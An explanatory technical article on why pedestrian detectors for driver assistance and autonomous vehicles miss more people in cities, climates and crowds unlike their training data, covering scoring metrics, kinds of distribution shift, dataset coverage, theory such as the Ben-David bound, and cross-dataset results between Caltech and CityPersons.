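# Pedestrian Detection Away from Where Its Training Data Were Collected: Cities, Climates and Autonomous Vehicles

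## How pedestrian detectors are trained, scored and affected by a change of place

Pedestrian detection is the task of finding people in sensor data, usually from a camera or a lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses), and marting where each person is. Carmakers have built it into driver assistance, where a human stays at the wheel. In an autonomous vehicle, the path-planning software depends on it directly. In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) judged a detection rate of about 90% acceptable for driver assistance if there are almost no false alarms, and argued that a driverless car needs a much higher rate.

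Modern pedestrian detectors are neural networks that learn from examples. A development team drives instrumented cars through several cities, annotators draw a box around each person in the recordings, and a training program adjusts the network until its boxes agree with the drawn ones. The collection site is the city or region where the recordings were made. If the cars then drive somewhere else, where crowds, streets, weather and clothing differ, the detector may miss more people. Researchers have measured this effect on published datasets, on single fleets in several cities, and in snow and rain. Their results depend heavily on how they score a detector and what they compare it with.

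### From a frame to a list of boxes

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) describes how two widely used families of detector process an image. A stack of network layers, the backbone, first turns the pixels into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that respond to edges, textures and shapes. The detector then lays a dense grid of candidate boxes of various sizes and proportions over these maps. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, uses a small extra network to select the candidates most likely to contain an object, and keeps 1,000 of them for an image of 640 by 480 pixels. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, keeps all 163,206. One component then adjusts the edges of each candidate to fit the object more tightly, while another gives it a score for every class and for "background". The detector discards candidates whose score for "person" falls below a confidence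 threshold. Several overlapping boxes may still surround the same pedestrian, so non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it heavily. The output is a short list of boxes, each with a class and a score.

Lidar detectors differ from camera detectors mainly in the first steps of processing. In *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, the paper that introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) sorted the laser points into a grid of cells 0.33 m wide, viewed from above, and a network placed three-dimensional boxes on the grid. The starting size for a pedestrian box was 0.9 by 0.86 by 1.71 m, and the network also estimated which way each person faced. Motro and Ghosh (2019) point out in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* that detectors for both sensors use classification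 followed by suppression.

A detector can miss a pedestrian at any step. Miller and colleagues traced each missed object in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object, to the component responsible. Most often, a candidate box surrounded the object but the classifier scored it as background, which accounted for 58% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 78% of RetinaNet's. Confusion with another class accounted for 12% and 10%, respectively. These figures cover all 80 classes, not just pedestrians, and the proportions vary with conditions. On pictures of household objects turned to odd angles, confusion between classes was the most common cause, whereas in footage from underground robots, 83% to 95% of misses were objects scored as background.

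If a detector labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, the planner still has a box to steer around, but a pedestrian scored as background is missing from the detector's output. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, therefore counts a matched box of the wrong class and an unmatched object as separate errors.

Engineers choose the threshold and the suppression limit by hand, and both settings can work less well in a new city. Braun and colleagues found that suppression removed the boxes of some people who were less than 40% hidden, because a neighbour's box overlapped theirs by more than the limit. A looser limit would have let through more duplicates. A setting that causes few errors on an empty pavement can therefore cause more in a crowd. *DRAFE* (2026), a system for detecting traffic objects across cities, is motivated by a similar concern that aggressive suppression can delete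 uncertain but correct boxes in a new city.

### Miss rate, LAMR, AP and APH

An evaluation program scores a detector by comparing the detector's boxes with those drawn by annotators. The usual criterion is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A pedestrian counts as found if the IoU exceeds 0.5. If the two boxes are the same size and differ only in horizontal position, they can be offset by just under a third of their width. Each labelled person can match only one box, so any further box on the same person counts as a false positive.

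With *tp* for people found, *fn* for people missed and *fp* for false positives, all at a confidence threshold *c*, Braun and colleagues define the miss rate and the number of false positives per image as

$$mr(c)=\frac{fn(c)}{tp(c)+fn(c)},\qquad fppi(c)=\frac{fp(c)}{\#\,\text{images}}$$

Suppose that 100 images contain 200 labelled pedestrians, and that a detector returns 180 boxes, of which 170 match a person. It has missed 30 of the 200 pedestrians, a miss rate of 15%, and its 10 unmatched boxes amount to 0.1 false positives per image. With a lower threshold, it might find 14 more people but produce 90 more false alarms, which would reduce the miss rate to 8% and increase the false positives to 1 per image. A miss rate therefore means little without the number of false positives per image, since almost any detector can miss fewer people by producing more false alarms.

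The log-average miss rate (LAMR) condenses this trade-off into one number:

$$\mathrm{LAMR}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{f}\log\, mr\Big(\underset{fppi(c)\le f}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; fppi(c)\Big)\right)$$

The sum runs over nine values of *f*, spaced evenly on a log scale from 0.01 to 1 false positive per image. For each value, the program picks the threshold whose false-positive rate is closest to *f* without exceeding it, and records the miss rate there. Averaging the logarithms gives a geometric mean, so a fall from 40% to 20% at one setting counts as much as a fall from 4% to 2% at another. Papers usually report LAMR as a percentage, and lower is better.

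Most published scores cover only a "reasonable" subset of people. In EuroCity Persons, these are people taller than 40 pixels and less than 40% hidden. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) object in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* that such rules can exclude a person standing right in front of the car. They propose a separate count for clearly visible people within 22 m, the distance they calculate a car needs for automatic emergency braking from 30 km/h on a slippery road. The choice of subset greatly changes the score. One detector in their survey has a LAMR of 8.7 on the reasonable subset of CityPersons, another street dataset, and 32.6 on its heavily hidden pedestrians.

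Lidar benchmarks more often report average precision (AP). Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled people that it finds, or one minus the miss rate. Lowering the threshold raises recall and generally costs precision. AP is the area under the resulting curve, which Sun and colleagues write as

$$\mathrm{AP}=100\int_0^1 \max\{\,p(r')\mid r'\ge r\,\}\,dr$$

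where *p(r)* is the precision at recall *r*. Braun and colleagues approximate the same area from eleven recall levels. Higher is better.

APH has the same form as AP, except that each correct box is weighted by the accuracy of its heading. The weight must be 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angular error, so that a heading 90 degrees off counts half. Sun and colleagues print it as θ/π, which would give a perfect heading a weight of 0. Their lidar detector reached an AP of 62.1 and an APH of 50.2 for the easier pedestrians. A drop in APH between two cities may therefore come partly from misjudged headings, and does not directly measure missed people.

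### Three ways in which a new place can differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) describes its forms in terms of the input *X*, here the sensor recording, and the correct output *Y*, here the label.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *P(X)*, changes, while the probability of each label given the input, *P(Y|X)*, stays the same. For example, people wearing long padded coats or carrying umbrellas have shapes that were rare in the training data, but any annotator would still label them as pedestrians.

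In label shift, which Ullrich and colleagues call target shift, the frequency of pedestrians, *P(Y)*, changes while their appearance, *P(X|Y)*, stays the same. EuroCity Persons, for example, averages 1.8 pedestrians per image in Leipzig and 9.5 in Lyon. A network trained on images with few people may give an ambiguous upright shape a low score, which is usually right for those images but too low in a crowd, where the shape is more likely to be a pedestrian.

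Concept shift is a change in *P(Y|X)*, meaning that the same picture has a different correct label. The usual cause is a difference in annotation rules. One team may count a cyclist, or a person behind a shop window, as a pedestrian where another does not. Braun and colleagues scored one pedestrian detector on the same images under two rules for riders. Its LAMR was 9.4 when the evaluation ignored boxes on riders and 11.0 when it counted them as false alarms.

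Missing labels also affect the detector itself, because training treats an unlabelled person as an example of background. When the same team deleted a quarter of the training boxes at random, LAMR rose from 9.4 to 11.7. Training on three quarters of the data with the labels intact raised it only to 10.0.

Moving a detector to a new place rarely produces only one form of shift. A denser crowd changes both how many people there are and how much of each is visible, so it causes label shift and covariate shift together. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) lists city, viewpoint, density and occlusion as reasons why detectors lose accuracy across datasets. Ullrich and colleagues add that the process that generates the data often cannot be observed, and conclude that in practice recognising a shift matters more than naming its type. That is sensible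 advice for a monitoring system, but a team deciding whether to record more crowds or more snow still needs to know the cause.

### Local baseline and transfer loss

Subtracting a detector's score in a new city from its score in the city where it was trained mixes the effect of the move with the difference in difficulty between the two test sets. One city may have more distant, hidden or badly lit pedestrians, and any detector, including one trained there, would score worse on them.

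The remedy is to train the same detector on data from the target site and run it on the same test frames. Its score is the local baseline, and the transfer loss is the gap between that baseline and the score of the detector trained elsewhere. Two of the datasets already mentioned can be used to calculate both. Braun and colleagues trained one network on 15,000 pedestrians from cities in the west of central Europe and another on 15,000 from cities in the east. Sun and colleagues compared San Francisco with the suburban sites of Phoenix and Mountain View.

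| Trained at → tested at | Measure | Score at home | Score at target site | Local baseline | Apparent effect of the move | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West → East | LAMR (lower is better) | 12.8 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 1.6 better | 2.0 |
| East → West | LAMR (lower is better) | 9.2 | 14.5 | 12.8 | 5.3 worse | 1.7 |
| Suburbs → San Francisco | APH (higher is better) | 20.6 | 29.7 | 47.6 | 9.1 better | 17.9 |

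The western and eastern detectors have nearly equal transfer losses. Simply subtracting each detector's home score from its away score hides this because the eastern test set was easier for both, so the western detector appears to improve in the east and the eastern one appears to do much worse in the west. The suburban lidar detector is a more extreme case, since its score rose by nine points in San Francisco but was still almost 18 points below that of a detector trained there.

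Transfer loss alone does not identify the cause of the gap. San Francisco supplied about 2.0 million pedestrian boxes for training and the suburbs 210,000, so the 17.9-point gap combines the effect of place with the effect of the number of examples. The European comparison fixed the number of examples in advance. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) does the same for shadow detection in overhead images, training its detectors on 450 images whether these come from the test city or from two other cities. Transfer loss also depends on the local baseline, because a poorly trained local detector makes the imported one look better than it is.

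### A missed frame and a missed person

All these scores are computed frame by frame, but a car encounters a pedestrian over many frames. Suppose a detector runs ten times a second and misses a given pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian for a full second (ten frames in a row) would be 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰, and a 10% miss rate would be of little concern.

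Motro and Ghosh call the assumption that frames are independent unrealistic for detectors that update frequently, since the chance of detection depends mostly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. A coat that is unfamiliar in one frame is still unfamiliar a tenth of a second later. Consider a hypothetical detector that misses 5% of pedestrians in 90% of frames because of their appearance, and misses everyone else in about 5.8% of frames. Its overall miss rate is again 10%, but the chance that a randomly chosen pedestrian goes unseen for ten frames is now at least 0.05 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.7%, which is more than a hundred million times the earlier figure. LAMR and AP do not distinguish this detector from one with the same miss rate for every pedestrian.

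Several findings suggest, though they do not directly show, that misses can persist. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports higher miss rates for people who stand with their legs together, are seen from the side or have a hidden joint. On the nuScenes driving dataset, *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that detectors picked up moving pedestrians more readily than standing, sitting or lying ones. A person waiting at a kerb can keep such a pose, and so stay hard to detect, for many seconds.

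*Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) deals with another kind of miss, in which the score collapses in one frame but is high in the frames just before and after it. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) allows a test to disregard such a miss if it is provably irrelevant to the driving task. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that, in simulated drives, the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. A car with a poor detector could still avoid a crash if the gaps were short enough.

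A tracker covers gaps in detection by linking boxes from frame to frame, estimating each object's motion and keeping a missing object on its list for a while. In the tracker of Sun and colleagues, each track has a score of at most 3 and loses 0.3 for every frame without a match, so a track with the maximum score reaches zero after ten misses, or one second. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a safety case in which a tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

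Tracking also depends on what the tracker assumes about missed detections. Motro and Ghosh give the example of a well-tracked car that the detector then misses three times in a row. If the tracker treats misses as independent, each with a 5% chance, its estimated probability that the car still exists falls to 0.11. If it assumes that one miss makes another more likely, the estimate stays at 0.875. Allowing for this persistence improved their overall tracking scores only slightly, from 73.4 to 74.7 with a weak detector and from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong one. No tracker can keep tracking a pedestrian whom the detector has never found.

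A detector can miss an object for a long time without causing a collision. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) describe a vehicle in the car's lane that a detector missed for about 16 seconds. Because both vehicles were slowing to a stop, avoiding a collision would have required braking at no more than 2.4 m/s², well short of an emergency stop. Between 65% and 93% of the errors they examined, including both missed objects and false detections, fell below their thresholds for a critical event. Their calculations use recorded drives, in which the car does not react to the detector's output, and they do not present this method as a substitute for testing the whole system.

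A second sensor helps to the extent that it misses different people from the first. Lidar measures distance and shape directly, and on nuScenes the lidar detectors found more pedestrians than the camera detectors and lost fewer as distance increased. In daytime highway work zones, *WorkIng* reports pedestrian AP (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.71 for a lidar detector, 0.12 for a camera detector and 0.64 for one that combines the two, so adding a camera does not automatically improve on lidar alone. Lidar also has persistent blind spots. Motro and Ghosh attribute their missing car partly to a black surface that absorbed the laser light. Radar returns a sparser set of points, which software groups into objects, and directly measures how fast each one is approaching.

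## How collection sites differ, and what theory predicts from the differences

The contents of a detector's training recordings partly determine how many more pedestrians it misses in a new city. In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found 647 papers since 2012 that introduce real-world driving datasets, from nearly 50 countries. But most research uses KITTI (from Karlsruhe in Germany), nuScenes or the Waymo Open Dataset, which together cover a handful of cities in Germany, the United States and Singapore. Yoo and colleagues measured use by citations, which they acknowledge is an imperfect proxy. Individual datasets also tend to be local. In the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), the average street-scene dataset covers 1.80 countries, and a few that span as many as 12 raise this average.

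### Place, season and crowding in the main datasets

Caltech, long a standard benchmark for pedestrian detection, consists of ten hours of video from a car in Los Angeles. CityPersons covers 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, and EuroCity Persons covers 31 cities in 12 European countries. Hasan, Liao and colleagues count 0.32 people per image in Caltech, 6.47 in CityPersons and 9.2 in EuroCity Persons (*Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, 2020).

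The last figure is probably too high, because it divides 201,323 people by 21,795 images. That number of people almost exactly matches the 201,398 pedestrians and riders that Braun and colleagues list for all 40,219 of their daytime images. Dividing by 40,219 gives 5.0 people per image, which would make EuroCity Persons less crowded than CityPersons. The lower figure also fits better with the average of 9.5 pedestrians in Lyon, which Braun and colleagues single out as very crowded. Counts for Caltech vary too. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *CityPersons*, give 1.4 persons per image. On either count, Caltech is much emptier than the European sets. It also shows the same people repeatedly, with only 1,273 different individuals in Hasan and colleagues' 42,782 images.

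EuroCity Persons is the only one of these three that covers all four seasons, from summer clothes to thick winter coats. It includes night and wet weather, but not heavy rain or heavy snowfall. The recordings last only 1.7 hours per city on average, so a city's average may reflect the weather on one day. Braun and colleagues think Leipzig has the fewest pedestrians per image because it rained during the recording. A detector trained on those images would learn from quiet, wet streets in Leipzig, and researchers testing it later could easily mistake the effect of the rain for an effect of the city.

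Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (*nuScenes*, 2019) chose Boston and Singapore because both have dense traffic. Boston supplies 55% of the labelled frames. Rain appears in 19.4% of frames, and 11.6% were taken at night. Frames contain 7 pedestrians on average, but each frame combines six cameras pointing in all directions, so this average is not comparable with a count from one forward-facing camera. The team picked its 1,000 scenes by hand, favouring busy junctions, jaywalkers and other difficult situations, so the crowding in nuScenes reflects this selection as well as the two cities. Braun and colleagues, by contrast, took every 80th frame without filtering. The weather categories in nuScenes are sun, cloud and rain. A companion set of 93,000 images, nuImages, adds some snow, according to *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023).

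India differs from all these places in how people use the road. *IDD-3D* (Dokania, Abdul Hafez and colleagues, 2022) recorded people walking among moving vehicles during two daytime drives through Hyderabad. Some frames contain 50 to 60 or more objects, but the average is about 14 (223,000 boxes in 15,500 lidar frames), against 35 in nuScenes. The Hyderabad data are denser than nuScenes only within about 25 m of the car, because tightly packed vehicles block the laser from reaching anything further away.

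Dokania and colleagues also tried pre-training, which means training a network on one dataset before training it on another. Pre-training the lidar detector CenterPoint on nuScenes raised its mean AP in Hyderabad from 50.0 to 52.0, but lowered its pedestrian AP from 28.6 to 22.5. With a different detector, pre-training on KITTI raised pedestrian AP from 19.5 to 23.7. The datasets differ in the lidar measurements they give the network as well as in where they were collected, so neither result isolates the effect of place.

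| Dataset | Places | Season, weather and light | Crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Los Angeles | One season, dry, day | 0.32 or 1.4 people per image |
| CityPersons | 27 cities in and near Germany | Three seasons, dry, day | 6.5 to 7.0 people per image |
| EuroCity Persons | 31 cities in 12 European countries | Four seasons, dry and wet, day and night | 5.0 or 9.2 people per daytime image |
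| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | Sun, cloud and rain, day and night | 7 pedestrians per all-round frame |
| IDD-3D | Hyderabad | Two daytime sessions | 14 objects of all kinds per lidar frame |

Datasets from 2025 and 2026 are broader, but the largest are of limited use for measuring missed pedestrians. *PAVE* (2025) contains over 140 hours from production cars in seven cities in China and the United States, and its only weather categories are clear and rain. The dataset in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) follows three German cities from summer 2025 to spring 2026 to capture the change of seasons, but contains only 11.8 hours. NVIDIA's 2025 dataset is far larger, at about 1,700 hours from 25 countries in Europe and North America. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) counts no object classes for it because none were available at the time of writing, and calculating a miss rate requires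 labelled pedestrians.

*CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) has the widest geographic coverage, with 36,204 hours of dashcam video from 238 countries and territories. Its boxes come from an existing detector, YOLOv11x, so any pedestrian that detector missed is absent from the labels. A new detector that missed the same pedestrians would appear to have missed nobody. Coverage is also uneven. The United States supplies 29% of the hours and Africa 3%, and 1% of the localities supply 69%.

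### Conditions that remain rare

Heavy snowfall is the clearest gap in the general datasets. Specialised winter datasets exist, such as CADC from the Region of Waterloo in Canada, but each covers a small area. Night is better represented. About 15% of the images in EuroCity Persons were taken at night, and 11% of the videos in CROWD contain only night driving. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* found that rural roads are even scarcer, and that Oceania appears in only three datasets, all involving Australia.

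A dataset can also include two conditions separately but never together. EuroCity Persons, for example, has winter coats and crowded pavements, but no crowd in heavy snow.

Summary scores can hide these gaps. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 265 datasets and scored those for perception partly on environmental diversity. The diversity score depends on how many kinds of weather, times of day, road types and places each dataset lists. Ten minutes of snow therefore count as much as ten hours, and a dataset whose creators say only that conditions were diverse receives the median value.

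To check whether neglected datasets reveal anything new, Yoo and colleagues ran a recent driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, on recordings of bad weather in northern Europe and of traffic in India, without retraining it. The model misread traffic lights and misjudged which road users to give priority. Yoo and colleagues present selected examples, which show that such failures happen but not how often.

### A higher miss rate from occlusion alone

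Pedestrians in crowded places are more often hidden from the camera, which can raise the miss rate even if they look the same as those in the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that more than 60% of the pedestrians in Caltech are fully visible, compared with fewer than 30% in CityPersons. Some images in CityPersons show about 100 people, many of them behind one another.

Suppose that a detector misses 5% of visible people and 40% of heavily occluded people, wherever it is. At the source site, 10% of people are heavily occluded, and at the target site 40% are. Its overall miss rates are

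$$0.9\times5\%+0.1\times40\%=8.5\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6\times5\%+0.4\times40\%=19\%$$

The overall miss rate more than doubles, although the detector's miss rate for each kind of person is unchanged. Whether this counts as transfer loss depends on the local baseline. If a detector trained at the target site also missed 5% and 40%, its overall miss rate would also be 19%, and the transfer loss would be zero. If training on local data lowered its miss rate for heavily occluded people to 30%, its overall miss rate would be 15%, and the transfer loss would be four percentage points.

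Training on hidden people can make such a difference. Braun and colleagues trained one detector on pedestrians up to 40% hidden and another on pedestrians up to 80% hidden. On a test set of people between 40% and 80% hidden, the first had a LAMR of 50.8 and the second 34.2. The second did slightly worse on the easier "reasonable" subset, with a LAMR of 7.9 compared with 7.4 for the first.

The same arithmetic helps separate causes. If a team labels a sample of the target site and finds that 40% of people are heavily occluded, it should expect a miss rate of 19%. If the measured rate is 25%, clothing, weather, lighting or other differences would account for the remaining six points. But the two categories are coarse, and two cities with equal shares of occluded people may still differ in what covers them. Braun and colleagues note that parked cars usually hide a person's legs, and that people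 with a hidden head are particularly hard to detect because the training data contain few of them.

### Why a confidence threshold can become too strict

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that 20% of boxes scored 0.20 contain a pedestrian. A score calibrated at one site can be wrong at another simply because pedestrians are more common there.

In a hypothetical example, each site has 10,000 candidate boxes. Pedestrians appear in 1% of them (100) at the source and 10% (1,000) at the target. Pedestrians look the same at both sites, and so does the background. At the source, 20 boxes score 0.20, and 4 of them contain pedestrians while 16 contain background. The target has ten times as many pedestrians, so 40 pedestrian boxes receive that score. It has slightly less background, so the 16 background boxes fall to about 14.5. Pedestrians therefore appear in about 73%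 of the target boxes that score 0.20 (40 of 54.5).

With *p* for the score, *π* for the share of candidate boxes that contain a pedestrian, and *S* and *T* for source and target, the general correction is

$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T}=\frac{p_S}{1-p_S}\times\frac{\pi_T/(1-\pi_T)}{\pi_S/(1-\pi_S)}$$

Here the odds at the source are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, and the final fraction is 11. The corrected odds are therefore 2.75, a probability of 2.75/3.75, or about 0.73. If the detector keeps its old threshold of 0.5, it discards all 40 of these people. To keep every box that is more likely than not to contain a pedestrian, engineers would have to lower the threshold on the uncorrected score to about 0.083.

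The miss rate does not change in this example, because each pedestrian is as likely as before to score below 0.5. But ten times as many people are present, so the detector misses ten times as many. A lower threshold would also be more useful than before, since most of the boxes it would add are now people. LAMR barely reflects these changes, because the evaluation program chooses new thresholds from the test data. AP would even rise, since a larger share of the detector's boxes would be correct. A detector can therefore have a good published cross-dataset score even when its fixed threshold is badly set for the new city.

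Applying the formula to a real detector is harder. The detector's scores may not be calibrated even at the source, partly because Faster R-CNN is trained on a selected sample of candidate boxes, where pedestrians may be more common than in a whole image. The team must also estimate the share of pedestrians at the target. Finally, the formula is valid only if appearance is the same at the source and the target, which is rarely true when the target has denser crowds.

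### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a general limit on the error of a classifier at a new site. Their result concerns a classifier *h* that sorts inputs into two classes, such as "pedestrian" and "background". Let *H* be the set of all classifiers that the training program could produce, and let ε(*h*) be the share of inputs that *h* gets wrong at a site. Then, for every *h* in *H*,

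$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

The term on the left is the error at the target, which is usually unknown. The first term on the right is the error at the source, which a team can measure on its own labelled recordings.

The middle term measures how different the two sites look to classifiers of this type:

$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim S}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-\Pr_{x\sim T}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Big|$$

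To calculate the divergence, one searches for the two classifiers whose rate of disagreement changes most between the sites. If they disagree on 10% of inputs at the source and 40% at the target, half the divergence is the difference, 0.30. This step needs no labels because it compares the classifiers only with each other.

The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in *H* can achieve. It is small if one classifier could work well at both sites, and large if the sites' annotation rules conflict, because then no classifier can match both sets of labels.

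To prove the bound, let *h\** be the classifier with the smallest combined error. At the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement at the target exceeds their disagreement at the source by at most half the divergence. At the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

With a source error of 5%, half the divergence at 0.30 and λ at 4%, the target error is at most 39%, but it could be 5% or lower. The bound is often very high because the divergence depends on the worst pair of classifiers in *H*. Neural networks are flexible enough that *H* may contain two classifiers that agree on every dry image and disagree on every snowy one. If it never snowed in the source and always snowed in the target, half the divergence would then reach its maximum of 1, and the bound would allow an error of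 100%. A team also cannot measure λ without labels from the target.

Braun and colleagues' day and night tests illustrate how little the bound predicts. The divergence and λ are the same in both directions, so only the source error can make the bound differ between them. If LAMR is treated loosely as an error, the detector trained by day had the lower source error (14.5, against 18.6 for the one trained at night) and therefore the lower bound. But it did much worse after the switch, with an LAMR of 33.4 at night (a transfer loss of 14.8 points), while the night detector scored 21.3 by day (a transfer loss of 6.8 points).

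The theorem also does not cover detection directly, because it leaves out how a detector places and suppresses boxes. Even when classifying individual candidate boxes, a classifier can have a low error and still miss many pedestrians. If 1% of candidate boxes contain a pedestrian, a classifier that labels every box as background has an error of 1% and a miss rate of 100%.

Many domain adaptation methods try to reduce the middle term by making the network's internal features look alike at both sites. The other terms limit how much this can help. Suppose again that pedestrians make up 1% of candidate boxes at the source and 10% at the target. If the features matched perfectly, any classifier using them would label the same share of boxes as pedestrians at both sites, so its error rates at the two sites would add up to at least 9%.

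### Importance weighting, and a source without snow

Importance weighting reuses source recordings to estimate or improve performance at the target. Each source example *x* receives the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

so an example that is four times as common at the target counts four times. If the correct label for a given input is the same at both sites, the weighted average error on source data equals the expected error at the target. A training program can use the same weights to pay more attention to conditions that are common at the target.

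In the occlusion example, visible people make up 90% of pedestrians in the source data and 60% at the target, so they get a weight of 60/90, or 0.67. Heavily occluded people rise from 10% to 40%, so they get a weight of 4. The weighted miss rate on the source data is 0.9 × 0.67 × 5% + 0.1 × 4 × 40%, or 19%, which matches the rate at the target.

Large weights make the estimate less reliable, because a few examples dominate it. A common measure is the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*². For 10,000 source pedestrians in the occlusion example, it is 5,000. Suppose instead that 30% of pedestrians at the target appear in snow, but only 0.1% of those at the source do. The ten source pedestrians in snow would each have a weight of 300, and the effective sample size would fall to about 110. Anything those ten happened to share, such as a dark coat or the same street, would strongly affect the result.

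The weights are also hard to estimate from images. Engineers often train a second classifier to tell source images from target images and convert its output into weights, but the classifier may pick up differences that have nothing to do with pedestrians. Braun and colleagues remark that even a human can see that KITTI and EuroCity Persons differ in colour and style. If the classifier can always identify the camera, almost every source image receives a weight near zero, including images that would have been useful.

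If the source contains no snow, the method fails because the weight for a snowy image would be 0.3 divided by zero. A program that calculates weights only for the images it has will still return an estimate, but that estimate applies only to the snowless part of the target. Suppose the detector misses 8% of pedestrians in snowless scenes. These pedestrians make up 70% of those at the target, so they contribute 5.6 percentage points to the overall miss rate. The remaining 30% could add anything from 0 to 30 points, so the true miss rate is between 5.6% and 35.6%, and reweighting the source data cannot narrow that range.

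## Training on one city's dataset and testing on another's

Researchers cannot use the Ben-David bound or importance weighting to predict how many pedestrians a detector will miss in a new city, so they have to measure it. The easiest way is a cross-dataset test, which means training a detector on one published dataset and running it on another without retraining. Hasan and colleagues did this with eight detectors, mainly between Caltech (Los Angeles) and CityPersons (27 cities in and near Germany).

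### Eight detectors between Los Angeles and Germany

Each detector was trained on the training set of a single dataset. Hasan and colleagues then calculated its LAMR on test or validation images, counting only people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. For Caltech, they used corrected labels.

Three of the eight are general-purpose object detectors. Cascade R-CNN passes its candidate boxes through a series of classifiers, each of which filters out harder false positives than the one before. Its backbone, HRNet, keeps the feature maps at high resolution, which preserves detail on people who appear small in the image. The other two detectors are versions of Faster R-CNN, one with a recent backbone and a plain one with an older backbone, VGG-16.

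The other five were designed to detect pedestrians. One is the version of Faster R-CNN that Zhang and colleagues adapted to Caltech. ALFNet refines its boxes in stages, and CSP locates the centre of each person without using candidate boxes. PRNet is intended to detect partly hidden people, and BGCNet uses the same HRNet backbone as Cascade R-CNN.

| Detector | Caltech → CityPersons | Local baseline | Transfer loss | CityPersons → Caltech | Local baseline | Transfer loss |
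|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 36.5 | 11.2 | 25.3 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.8 | 16.4 | 24.4 | 11.8 | 9.7 | 2.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, plain | 52.4 | 24.1 | 28.3 | 17.6 | 12.2 | 5.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, adapted | 46.9 | 15.4 | 31.5 | 21.1 | 8.7 | 12.4 |
| ALFNet | 47.3 | 12.0 | 35.3 | 17.8 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| CSP | 43.7 | 11.0 | 32.7 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| BGCNet | 41.4 | 8.8 | 32.6 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
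| PRNet | no score | 10.8 | – | 10.7 | no score | – |

The losses differ greatly between the two directions. Cascade R-CNN trained in Los Angeles has a LAMR of 36.5 on CityPersons, more than three times the local baseline of 11.2. Roughly speaking, it misses over a third of reasonably large people mostly in view. The seven detectors scored in this direction have LAMRs from 36.5 to 52.4 and transfer losses from 24.4 to 35.3 points.

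For detectors trained on CityPersons and tested on Caltech, LAMR ranges from 8.8 to 21.1 across all eight, and transfer loss ranges from 2.1 to 12.4 across the seven with a local baseline. Four of the eight have a lower LAMR on Caltech than on CityPersons because Caltech is the easier test. Hasan and colleagues call Cascade R-CNN's 8.8 comparable to its local baseline of 6.2, although it is about 40% higher.

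Hasan and colleagues attribute part of the loss to tuning detectors for one benchmark. The table supports this to some extent, since each of the three general-purpose detectors has a smaller transfer loss than any of the pedestrian designs, in both directions. Some of this difference arises because the general-purpose detectors, particularly the two versions of Faster R-CNN, have weaker scores when trained and tested on the same dataset. BGCNet and Cascade R-CNN make a better comparison because they share a backbone. BGCNet is ahead by more than two points when both are trained and tested on the same dataset, but behind by 1.4 to 4.9 points when they are tested on a different one.

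Comparisons between other rows are less reliable because ALFNet, CSP and PRNet use a smaller backbone, ResNet-50. When Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN on web and surveillance images and tested it on CityPersons, replacing HRNet with ResNet-50 worsened its LAMR from 12.8 to 16.0.

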